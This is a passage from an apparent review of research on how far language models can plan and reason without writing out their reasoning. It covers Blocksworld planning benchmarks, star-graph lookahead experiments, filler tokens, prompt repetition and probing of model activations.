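| 3. Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4. Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5. Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
| 6. Stack A on B | A on B, B on C |

At the start, the only legal actions are to unstack C and to pick up B. Stacking B on C first meets part of the goal but buries A under both other blocks. A plan that begins this way has to take the tower apart and needs ten actions in total. The right first action therefore depends on a move at the end of the plan.

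### From GPT-3 to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Valmeekam and colleagues introduced the best-known set of such problems in *PlanBench* (2022). In a companion paper, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), they tested models on 600 Blocksworld problems with at most five blocks. GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, solved none of the five-block problems, and none of their correct plans had more than eight actions. GPT-4 was the best model in *PlanBench* but still did badly on most of the tests.

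In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the group gave 600 problems to standard models and to o1, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) summarises this line of work as showing that even models like o1 cannot plan reliably.

That summary now looks dated. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 45 new Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, some needing plans of more than 1,000 actions. They have since added Gemini 3.1 Pro to the comparison. The best of three specialised planning programs solved 29 of the 45 problems.

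| Model | Problems solved (of 45) |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 |
| GPT-5 | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 |

The researchers also replaced every name in the problems with a random string. GPT-5 then solved only 12 problems and GPT-4.1 none, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 31 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 39. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently recognised Blocksworld despite the random names, so familiarity may still have helped it.

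*How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reports much weaker results from running the PlanBench problems on eight models between June and September 2026. On average, 56% of plans were valid for three-block problems and 30% for a harder set. The models included both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Sol and open models with as few as 8 billion parameters. The averages also leave out cases where a model timed out or produced nothing usable, which made up about a third of the expected plans across the whole study.

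Across all the problems, 58% of the invalid plans broke a rule with the first action. One of these problems starts from the position above but takes only two actions to solve, picking up B and stacking it on C. Google's Gemma 4 26B began by trying to pick up from the table a block that was on top of another block. A model can avoid such an error just by checking the starting position, so the error has little to do with looking ahead.

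### Microsoft's comparison of nine models

In 2025, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft tested a wider range of planning tasks in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*. They compared four conventional models, such as GPT-4o, with five reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

In the calendar task, a model has to find a meeting time that fits everyone's availability, time zones and priorities. The researchers also created two new sets of NP-hard problems, which no known method solves quickly as they grow. In the travelling salesman problem, the model has to find the shortest round trip through 6 to 13 cities. In 3SAT, it has to set 4 to 15 variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds, or determine that no setting works.

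| Task | Conventional models | Reasoning models | Difference between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar planning | 28–51% | 62–89% | 39 points |
| Travelling salesman | 9–21% | 30–56% | 32 points |
| 3SAT | 13–25% | 62–96% | 59 points |
| Maze navigation | 45–57% | 48–80% | 15 points |

In the maze questions, the path is already marked, so the model doesn't have to find a route. It only has to count the turns or say where the exit lies relative to the start. The questions are multiple choice, so guessing accounts for part of every score. Only o1 and o3-mini did well, at 80% each, while DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional model.

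These differences are between different models, so they are not accuracy gaps in the sense used so far. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51% on calendar planning and the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 89%, but the two models differ in their training and in how much they write. The jump from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in Blocksworld has the same problem. Valmeekam and colleagues make a similar point about o1 when they class it as a new kind of model with an unknown design.

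Balachandran and colleagues say they prompted the conventional models to answer step by step, so these models also wrote out their reasoning, and the study contains no direct-answer scores. It shows that models trained to reason at length plan better than models that write shorter chains of thought, but it provides no evidence about what either group can do silently.

### Switching reasoning off in one model

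Huang and colleagues compared a single model, Qwen3.5-27B, with thinking on and off. They used ACPBench-Hard, a set of open-ended questions about planning problems, such as which actions are possible now, what an action would change, or which action to take next. The model answered 47.8% of 800 questions correctly with thinking off and 62.0% with thinking on.

For the direct condition, they turned the thinking setting off, showed the model examples that contained only answers, and asked for only an answer. But they don't report checking whether the replies contained reasoning, and the system prompt used in both conditions included instructions for formatting a reasoning trace. If some direct replies did contain reasoning, the true gap is probably larger than 14 points.

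*Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be, although it used general question sets rather than planning tasks. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended questions. Strict instructions to give only the answer worked for about 40% of open-ended replies, on average across five models, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. Such instructions are not enough without a cap on reply length.

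*How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026) reports another test of this kind on models that control an agent in a simulated environment. With thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 did better at planning overall but worse at precise actions such as navigation and alignment. Turning thinking off doesn't by itself rule out reasoning in the reply here either.

Armony and colleagues instead compared two prompts on problems about satellite observations. One contained a solved example, and the other had the models track the state after each action. State tracking raised the share of plans that broke no rules from 44% to 96%, but the share that also reached the goal rose only from 10% to 17%. Writing down each state seems to help models avoid illegal actions much more than it helps them choose useful ones. The comparison is rough because the discarded plans could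 affect the two prompts differently, and the solved-example prompt did not guarantee that models answered without written reasoning.

Some planning questions are too hard for Qwen3.5-27B with or without chain of thought. Huang and colleagues grouped the ACPBench-Hard questions by how much they depend on working out which positions are reachable. On the hardest quarter, the model scored about 5% even with thinking on. Its failure to answer these questions directly is therefore not evidence that they require chain of thought.

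The direct scores may also understate what the models compute. Huang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, to predict whether a proposed answer was valid. The probe was right 66% of the time and the models' own judgements were right 50% of the time, averaged over several sizes of Qwen3.5, with and without thinking. Some of the information needed for a correct judgement was in the activations, but the models did not use it.

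### Simple rules and lucky guesses

Many planning problems can also be solved with little planning. In Blocksworld, a model can put every block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This always works and takes at most four actions per block, so even a problem with 477 blocks needs fewer than 2,000 actions. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did this in its written reasoning. They accepted any valid plan, so their scores do not show whether a model can look ahead to find a short one.

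This rule happens to produce the shortest plan for the three-block problem above, but in the version where only B has to move, it takes at least four actions instead of two. Requiring the shortest plan would therefore expose the rule only on some problems. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) examines how close models' plans come to the best possible.

Guessing can also solve many small problems. Balachandran and colleagues let GPT-4o attempt travelling salesman problems up to 256 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. On an easy set, its score rose from 42% to 95%, close to o1's. But the smallest problems have six cities and only 60 different round trips, so 256 random guesses would find the shortest one about 99% of the time. The largest have 13 cities and about 240 million round trips, and on a hard set the extra attempts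 did not significantly improve GPT-4o's score.

A quarter of the 3SAT problems have so many conditions that usually no setting of the variables satisfies them all. A program that always answered "no solution" would get most of these right and score nearly 25% overall, about the same as the best conventional model. The conventional models often proposed solutions where none existed, so they were not following this rule, but a score of 25% on this test is still not evidence that a model searched for a solution, silently or in writing.

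### The plan as a working record

Rules and guesses can inflate the score on any kind of question. In planning problems, a model that writes only the plan can also use it as a chain of thought. In the three-block problem, once the model has written "unstack C from A, put down C", those words are part of its input. It can infer from them that all three blocks are now on the table, and only four actions remain. Before each new action, it gets at least one more forward pass and can use all the actions it has already written.

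The rule of unstacking the blocks first works especially well with such a record. At each step, the model only has to check whether any block still needs to come down and, if not, find the next block in the goal tower. It never has to hold the rest of the plan in its activations. A model could in principle write a correct plan of 1,000 actions this way, with no reasoning text before it, and still be unable to look two moves ahead silently.

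A high direct score on full plans is therefore poor evidence of latent reasoning. The accuracy gap is also a misleading measure of how much the model needs written working. If a model scores 80% with a chain of thought and 70% when it writes only the plan, the ten-point gap reflects the difference between two kinds of written working. The model might score far lower if it could write neither.

An experimenter can remove the record by asking for less than the full plan. In the three-block problem, the experimenter could ask only for the first action, "unstack C from A", which the model must choose before writing any other action. The experimenter could also ask only for the length of the shortest plan, which is 6, and the model must work this out without listing any actions.

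Both questions need safeguards against guessing. When there are two legal first actions, a random choice is right half the time, and a model that always begins by taking towers apart would also choose correctly. The plan's length is only slightly harder to guess. It is always even, because every move takes two actions, and the PlanBench problems that Corrêa and colleagues describe never need more than 16 actions, so there are eight possible answers.

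Changing the goal while keeping the starting position would help, because a model that follows a fixed rule for the first action would get one of the two versions wrong. If B only has to go on C, for example, the right first action becomes "pick up B" and the shortest plan becomes two actions long. Larger problems with many legal first actions would further reduce the chance of guessing correctly.

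None of the studies above reports direct scores for such questions under a strict limit on the reply. ACPBench-Hard comes closest, since one of its eight tasks is to name the next action towards the goal, but Huang and colleagues do not give a separate direct score for it. In star-graph puzzles, the model also has to name only the next point on a path, and experimenters can control how far ahead it has to look.

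## Graph search: how many steps ahead a model can look in one pass

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, with links between some of them. In a star graph, branches of equal length lead out from a central node. In a star-graph puzzle, the model gets a list of the links and the name of the node at the end of one branch, and it has to name the first node on the way there from the centre. Since the answer is only that one node, the model can't use the start of its answer as intermediate steps.

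### A small example

Suppose node 12 is the centre of a graph with three branches of three nodes each:

- 12 – 7 – 31 – 4
- 12 – 25 – 9 – 18
- 12 – 40 – 2 – 33

The model doesn't see the branches laid out like this. It gets the nine links in random order:

31–4, 12–25, 2–33, 7–31, 9–18, 12–40, 25–9, 12–7, 40–2

If the target is 18, the answer is 25. Only one link contains 18, and it leads to 9. The other link containing 9 leads to 25, which is linked to the centre. One could also start at the centre and follow all three branches outwards until one reaches 18.

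Nothing else in the list favours 25. Nodes 7 and 40 also have one link to the centre and one link outwards, and the node numbers and the order of the links are random. A model that doesn't trace the path can at best guess among the centre's three neighbours, and it will be right a third of the time.

If each branch had only two nodes, the puzzle would need no lookahead, because the target's only neighbour would be the answer. The model could find the link containing the target and copy the other number.

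A lookahead step is one link in the path between the centre and the target, so the example needs three steps. Strictly, two lookups are enough to get from 18 to 25, and the third only confirms that 25 is next to the centre.

The equal branches matter because models readily use local cues when a graph contains them. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) tested models on less regular graphs. Those trained to answer directly scored well on problems like those in their training, but their accuracy depended strongly on how many links led into each candidate answer, which suggests that they weren't really searching. A star graph has no such cue, or any equivalent of the Blocksworld rule that one can always unstack everything first.

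### Training at a single depth

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, used star graphs to measure how many steps models can learn to take silently. They tested graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, starting at a depth of three nodes per branch. They trained a fresh copy of the model on each combination of depth and number of branches. If the model succeeded for at least one number of branches, they went on to the next depth.

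The training data gave only the correct first node, with no information about the nodes in between. The researchers did not train any model on easy graphs before hard ones, and they kept the test graphs out of the training data.

Accuracy is hard to compare across graphs because guessing succeeds half the time with two branches and a tenth of the time with ten. The researchers therefore corrected for guessing in the usual way, using a guessing rate of 1/*b* for *b* branches, and called the result skill. Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. An accuracy of 70% is a skill of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten.

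A model counts as able to plan at some depth if its score, for at least one number of branches, is too high to put down to luck. If it gets *n* of *N* test graphs right, the probability of doing at least that well by guessing is

sum from *i* = *n* to *N* of C(*N*, *i*) × (1/*b*)ⁱ × (1 − 1/*b*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* graphs out of *N*. Xu and colleagues required this probability to be at most 1 in 100,000. With 100 test graphs, a model has to get 72 right if there are two branches and 26 right if there are ten.

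The next table gives the greatest depth at which each model passed. The last column is for models that had no training on the task but were given three solved examples in the prompt.

| Model | Training graphs | Depth after training | Depth with examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 100,000 | 3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | 4 |
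| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 7 |

The small transformer has eight layers and 1.6 million parameters, and it was trained from scratch. Qwen2.5-7B has no score in the last column because it kept writing out its reasoning when told not to. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers could only prompt it, with its reasoning setting at "none".

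GPT-4o looked only two steps further ahead than the small transformer. Larger models were mainly better at handling many branches. The small transformer never solved graphs with ten branches, even at depth three, while Qwen2.5-7B solved them perfectly but got no deeper. GPT-4o solved graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in total) but failed on those with two branches of six (13 nodes), so graph size doesn't explain the failures.

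A lack of layers doesn't seem to be the cause. Xu and colleagues gave the small transformer 16 and then 32 layers, and in other runs more attention heads or longer activation vectors, but it still failed at depth four. Qwen2.5-32B, which has 64 layers, failed at depth five.

During training, the small transformer in most settings first learned to name any neighbour of the centre, which brought its accuracy to the level of guessing. It then either quickly reached nearly perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training graphs, which didn't help with new ones. The fine-tuned language models went through the same two stages, and when they failed, it was in the second.

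The results are also uneven, which a single number per model doesn't show. At depth five, Qwen3-32B had a skill of 0.99 with four or five branches and about 0 with two, three or ten. GPT-4o solved graphs with two, three, five and ten branches but was at chance with four. Four branches can't need more lookahead than five, so luck in the training run is a likelier explanation than a limit on lookahead. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) ran each setting 11 times on the same kind of puzzle, and in several settings some runs succeeded and others failed. One failed run at depth six is therefore weaker evidence than its near-zero score suggests, although all the models Xu and colleagues trained at that depth failed with every number of branches.

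### Discovering a method and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues then tested the successful models on deeper graphs without further training. Qwen3-32B was trained only on graphs of depth five, but it stayed above chance up to depth eight. For GPT-4o, also trained at depth five, the paper gives a limit of eight in its abstract and nine in its main text. Yet models trained directly on graphs of depth six, seven or eight never did better than guessing.

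So these models could carry out a longer silent search than they could learn from training only at that depth. A copy of Qwen3-32B trained on easier graphs can search six steps ahead silently. Someone who trained the model only at depth six would have found a skill of 0 for direct answers and nearly 1 with a chain of thought, which would have looked like excellent evidence that it can't search that far silently.

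Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* why discovery quickly gets harder as the number of steps grows. If a network can do *C* different operations at each step, and only one is the right lookup, it has to search through *C*ˡ methods for a task with *l* steps. With ten operations, there are 1,000 three-step methods and a million six-step ones. One wrong step leads to an arbitrary node, so a method with five correct steps out of six does no better than a guess, and training has no partial success to build on.

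This argument assumes that the network treats each step as a separate choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a star graph needs the same lookup at every step, so a network biased toward repeating one operation would have only *C* methods to try. Pretraining might give a large language model some of this bias, which would explain how GPT-4o reached depth five with only 100 training graphs. A model that has learned the method at depth five also already has the right lookup, so at greater depths it only has to repeat it more times.

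Repeating it silently also has a limit. Skill fell steadily as the graphs got deeper than those in training, and many of the wrong answers were nodes on the correct branch. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors and a smaller share of the errors of more capable models. In the example above, a model making this error would answer 9 instead of 25 because it started from the right end but stopped too soon.

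To see how the small transformer searched, Xu and colleagues measured the share of its attention that went to links on the correct path. In failed runs, this share was about 1/*b*, where *b* is the number of branches, as expected if attention were spread equally across them. In successful runs with at least three branches, it was much higher. With four and five branches, the lower layers attended to the target and the higher layers moved back towards the centre. This pattern is consistent with a backward search from the target, but the researchers didn't alter the attention to test whether the answer changed.

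The puzzle became easy when models were trained to write out the path from the target back to the first node. All the Qwen models learned to do this within about 20 training updates, even at a depth of 20, where their average skill was at least 0.99. The small transformer learned most settings but failed on some with many branches. The models therefore have no trouble with the individual lookups or the puzzle's format, so the premise that a model knows the parts is more secure here than for most factual questions.

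The researchers also tried removing the written steps one at a time, the method that taught a small network to multiply. This raised the small transformer's depth from three to six on graphs with two branches, but didn't help on graphs with more branches. They attribute these failures to the network's limited capacity, but it looks more as if training broke down when the written steps disappeared. In many of the failed settings the network got no answers right, although naming any neighbour of the centre would have been right at least a tenth of the time.

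Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that models trained differently solved the same kind of puzzle at least five times deeper in one pass, while models trained on answers alone again managed only a few steps.

### Complete failure, and near-perfect search

Two earlier studies of graph search reached opposite conclusions. Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the star-graph puzzle and reported that models could not learn it. They trained three models on 200,000 graphs: a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. All three did about as well as guessing, scoring 48 to 50% on graphs with two branches and 19 to 20% on graphs with five.

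Bachmann and Nagarajan's models had to write the whole path, starting from the centre. During training, a language model sees the correct earlier text when it predicts each token. Once it has the first node after the centre, it can find each later one by looking up the next link, without planning. The researchers call this a Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its owner's reactions. Because the model can predict the later nodes this way, it doesn't learn to plan the path from them, and only the first node is left to learn from. GPT-2 Large was still at chance when the researchers trained it to predict only that node.

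Bachmann and Nagarajan's results conflict less with those of Xu and colleagues than they seem to. Bachmann and Nagarajan count the centre node in a path's length, so their shortest branches have four nodes beyond it. At that depth, the small transformer and Qwen2.5-7B also failed in the later study. Nobody had previously tried depth three, where both succeed, and the models that succeed at depth four or five are far larger than GPT-2.

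Bachmann and Nagarajan also found two ways to make the puzzle learnable. One was to have the model write the path backwards from the target, which amounts to a chain of thought. This brought accuracy close to 100% in most settings, including branches of 19 nodes. The other was to hide the earlier nodes of the path during training, so that the model had to predict the entire path from the list of links. GPT-2 Large then solved 98.8% of graphs with two branches of nine nodes, although it failed when the branches had 19. It had to choose the first node before writing anything, so it was looking nine steps ahead. GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, therefore looked more steps ahead in one pass than GPT-4o did after training on answers alone.

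Frydenlund reproduced the original failure and traced part of it to how models process the graph. A small transformer learned the puzzle in every run when he put the question before the graph and shuffled the branches but kept each branch's links in order, but it never learned the puzzle when he shuffled all the links. An ordinary language model can use only earlier text at each position, and the link it needs may come later in the list. A network without this restriction succeeded in nearly every run at depth four when it also had more layers and was trained on examples that paired the same graph with different targets.

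The most optimistic result comes from Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. They trained six-layer transformers to name the next node on a path through several kinds of graph. A network trained on equal numbers of problems at every lookahead up to 20 performed almost perfectly in all tests, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of at least 15 silent steps. A network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also handle 13 and 14, but no higher.

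The network managed this with six layers by storing, for each node, the set of nodes reachable from it, and combining these sets at each layer. If 25 leads to 9 and 9 leads to 18, one layer can work out that 25 leads to 18. The next layer can join two paths of two links into one of four, so the reach can double with each layer. Saparov and colleagues found this method in the trained networks by altering individual attention weights and inputs, and did not find it in an untrained one. The trained networks often combined smaller sets than they could have, which would explain why they failed at lookaheads much longer than those in their training.

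*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a formal version of this point. For any *k* of at least 3, it constructs a transformer with *k* layers that can look ahead 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps. With eight layers, as in the small transformer of Xu and colleagues, that is 33 steps. The construction lets every position use both earlier and later text. But Frydenlund also wrote a program, more complicated than the others, proving that a transformer restricted to earlier text can solve star graphs. Neither proof implies that ordinary training would find such a solution.

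Xu and colleagues reconcile the three studies by pointing to the mix of graph depths used in training. A network trained on both easy and hard graphs can first learn to search one or two steps ahead and then extend that method, whereas a network trained on a single depth has to learn all the steps at once.

I think this is probably the main reason, and models trained at depth five succeeded on deeper graphs, which supports it. But the studies differ in other ways. Saparov and colleagues used 883 million training examples, compared with 100,000 for the small transformer, and their networks could attend to later text, which Frydenlund found makes a large difference. Training the small transformer on several depths, with everything else unchanged, would isolate the effect of the mixture.

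Even with mixed training, fewer networks learned the task as Saparov and colleagues made the graphs larger, and extra parameters didn't help. Networks trained to write out a depth-first search, which follows a path until it ends and then goes back to try another, also struggled on larger graphs. In a star graph, the way back from the target never forks, so each written step is a simple lookup, but a general search has to keep track of the nodes already visited and choose between several continuations.

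### How reliable seven steps are

To count as able to plan at some depth, a model only has to beat guessing. This matters little for the fine-tuned models, which were nearly always either close to perfect or at chance. GPT-5.4 declined gradually. These are its accuracies on graphs with ten branches, where guessing gives 10%:

| Depth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 100% | 89% | 56% | 25% |
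| Three examples | 100% | 100% | 83% | 42% |

With examples, GPT-5.4 is reliable up to depth four and wrong more than half the time at depth six, at least with this many branches. With two branches, it got 83% right at depth six, but guessing would get 50%. Seven is therefore the greatest depth at which the researchers could detect any ability, and the model shouldn't be expected to plan that far ahead reliably.

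A model can also fail a test despite having some ability. Without examples, GPT-5.4's official limit is a depth of five. At depth six with ten branches, it got 25 of 100 graphs right, one short of the 26 needed to pass. Its skill was also above zero for each of the other four branch counts, which would be very unlikely if it were only guessing. A model that gets 25 out of 100 right could have a true accuracy as high as 34%.

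Seven is a lower bound for other reasons too. When Xu and colleagues tested a model with both fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, fine-tuning reached the same depth or one step more, so it might also take GPT-5.4 further. They tried only one few-shot prompt, which contained three examples. Repeating the problem raised some other models' direct scores in arithmetic, and it might help here too.

Hidden reasoning is a concern with GPT-5.5's arithmetic scores, but it probably didn't inflate the figure. GPT-5.4 was at chance at depth eight, even with examples. If it had been using hidden reasoning, it should have had no trouble at that depth, because the much smaller Qwen models handle depth twenty when they can write out their reasoning.

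The study doesn't give a score for GPT-5.4 with a chain of thought, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy gap, though the gap at depth eight is very likely large. The results support the conclusion that GPT-5.4, under the two prompts tried, can't reliably search more than about four or five steps ahead in a star graph without writing. They don't support the stronger claim, made in an appendix, that the work confirms written reasoning to be a fundamental necessity. The main text says that deeper silent planning may be possible.

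Star graphs measure how far a model can look ahead when the task requires it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* instead examined what models do in ordinary text, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some chose "an" over "a" because they were already planning to write "accountant", and such planning became more common with size. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often picked the rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Nobody seems to have published comparable star-graph scores for frontier models released since GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

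## Extra tokens without content: do models need the words or only the computation?

A chain of thought puts intermediate results into the text, where every layer can use them, and adds tokens, each of which brings more computation. The accuracy gap doesn't show which of these the model was missing. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer, help separate the two because they add computation but no intermediate results.

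### What a row of dots can add

Brauer and colleagues tested models on small systems of equations. In one, the variable bec is 50, cad is 2 × bec − 21, and the model must find 2 × cad − 29. The steps are 2 × 50 = 100, 100 − 21 = 79, 2 × 79 = 158 and 158 − 29 = 129.

With a chain of thought, a model can write "cad = 79". The number is then available from the first layer on every later pass, so the model has all its layers for the remaining two steps. With dots instead, the dots are the same whether cad is 79 or 12. The model may still work out 79 in its activations at one of the dots, but if the number first appears in layer 40, later positions can use it only from layer 41 upwards. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, so the last two steps must fit into the remaining 20 or so, just as they would without any dots.

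In a model with *L* layers, *n* filler tokens add about *n* × *L* layer computations, but no sequence of dependent steps can pass through more than *L* layers. A chain of thought of *n* tokens raises that limit to about *n* × *L*. Filler should therefore help most when the work splits into independent parts. For example, to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model can recall each number at a different filler token.

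Filler adds no layers, so if a model answers a question with filler but not without it, a shortage of layers can't explain the failure.

### Early failures, and two tasks where dots worked

Filler tokens did little to improve the accuracy of 2023 models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites tests in which GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better on common question sets with filler tokens than when answering directly. GPT-4 did gain about ten points on GSM8K, but it showed no clear improvement on three other mathematical tasks.

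Pfau and colleagues wanted to know whether transformers can't use filler tokens or just hadn't learned to. They trained a small four-layer Llama model from scratch on a task called 3SUM, in which the model gets a list of short digit strings and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. In the list 01, 10, 73, 27, the last three do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10, which counts as zero without the carry.

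A list of 12 strings contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs. With enough dots, the model can add one pair at each dot in one layer and check in the next whether a third string completes the sum. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot. The checks at different dots don't depend on one another, so they need many positions but few layers.

With 12 strings of three digits, the version of the model with dots reached 100% accuracy. The version without dots reached 66%, which is close to guessing, even though it had trained for five times as many steps. With six strings, both versions could learn the task.

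The comparison is not entirely fair, because half the training data for the model with dots consisted of solutions with the pair sums written out, while the model without dots was trained only on answers. The multiplication experiments showed that information about intermediate results can help a great deal. But a further test suggests that the dots themselves mattered. The researchers froze all but the last attention layer of a trained model and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with about 60% of the dots.

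In the second task, the model had to count the pairs of strings that add up to zero. A shift had changed all the digits, and only the last token of the input specified the shift. The filler was the input, repeated with dots in between. The best of five runs scored 94% with filler, 79% without it and 95% with a chain of thought.

Learning to use the dots was difficult. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots and answers alone, 3SUM accuracy stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without dots. Training on written solutions whose steps depended on earlier results failed to transfer to dots in eight of nine runs. Most human reasoning has this sequential form, so the researchers thought the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

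Filler tokens such as dots have a limit that training cannot remove. Without a chain of thought, transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Adding dots makes the circuit wider but not deeper, so transformers stay in this class as long as the number of dots grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input. A long enough chain of thought lets them solve problems outside it. Deciding whether two nodes in an arbitrary graph are connected is thought to lie outside TC⁰, so dots should not make this possible for graphs of every size.

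### Counting to 300

Later models benefit from filler although, as far as anyone outside the companies knows, nobody trained them to use it. In Greenblatt's chained questions about real facts, a count from 1 to 300 had these effects:

| Model | Hops | Without the count | With the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 46% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 17% | 31% |
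| Claude Opus 4 | 3 | 5% | 7% |

Opus 4 answered nearly twice as many two-hop questions with filler as without it. This is a larger gain than one might have expected, because the second hop depends on the first. For the additional questions, the model knew the facts and had enough layers, but it didn't answer correctly with a plain prompt. Filler barely helped on three-hop questions, which could mean that they need more sequential steps than the model can take.

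Baherwani and colleagues placed a count from 1 to 100 before the answer in their arithmetic tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the ten models whose replies they could start with "Answer:".

| Model | Four-digit multiplication | Nested arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +10.0 | +11.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +7.3 | −1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +5.7 | +0.6 |
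| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +4.8 | +8.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | +4.3 | +0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +3.1 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +1.0 | +10.7 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −0.1 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5 | −3.0 | +1.5 |

Only the two Claude models gained clearly on both tasks. All the open models gained little or nothing on nested arithmetic, the more sequential task, but several gained on multiplication. This fits the idea that filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but the Claude and Gemini results show that filler can also help with sequential problems.

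The study's largest gain, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, is probably spurious. When asked to count first, the model wrote out reasoning in about 90% of its replies. The researchers discarded those replies, so the score is based on the few that remained. Opus 4.5 wrote out reasoning in about 60% of its replies, and its score fell from 67% to between 57% and 58% once the researchers prevented this.

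### Repeating the question

Repeating the question often helps about as much as counting, as it did for Opus 4.5 on Greenblatt's competition problems. Repetition usually helped weaker models more than filler did. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model to gain measurably from repetition.

Repeating a question adds tokens, as dots do, but it also lets the model process each word of the question again with the whole question available. In the first copy, the model can use only the words up to that point.

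Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested prompt repetition on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which they told not to reason. Repeating the prompt once improved accuracy significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly lowered it. Their threshold for significance was lenient, but chance would produce only a handful of such improvements. One task was to give the 25th name in a list of 50. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on it rose from 21% to 97%, presumably because the model processed the second copy of the list with the question already in context.

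When Leviathan and colleagues padded the prompt with full stops to the same length instead of repeating it, accuracy did not improve, so the extra computation alone does not explain why repetition helped these models on these tasks. The gains from repetition nearly disappeared when the models reasoned step by step. The researchers point out that written reasoning often begins by restating the question anyway.

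In *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a benchmark of reading and mathematics questions in 43 languages, repetition helped a GPT model that answered without reasoning but did not help Claude Haiku.

### Decoding the computation at the dots

If models use filler dots for useful computation, the intermediate results should be present in the activations at those dots. Brauer and colleagues looked for them in July 2026, using open models because the method needs access to activations. They first measured how much filler helped on four tasks. The table shows accuracy without and with filler.

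| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add a given number to one recalled fact | 54% → 72% | – |
| Add two recalled facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Give a letter of an unstated name | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a small system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Kimi K2 was tested on an easier version of the equations, so the last row can't be used to compare the two models. Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason in writing, also improved with that reasoning suppressed, from 39% to 48% on sums of two facts and from 31% to 46% on equations.

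The researchers read the activations with the logit lens. This method takes activations from a middle layer and applies the model's last step, which normally turns the final activations into a next-token prediction. In sums of two facts, the first was most readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the total appeared in the last layers just before the answer.

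A readable number might still have no effect on the answer, so the researchers replaced the stored activations at the dots with those from another question. In one test, both questions involved adding the same number to different facts. After the swap, DeepSeek V3 ranked the other question's answer 11th among possible next tokens, up from 96th, and gave it as the answer in 13% of cases. In sums of two facts with 50 dots, swapping only the 12 positions where the first fact was readable produced 93% of the effect of swapping all 50. This is good evidence that the model recalls facts at particular dots and then uses them.

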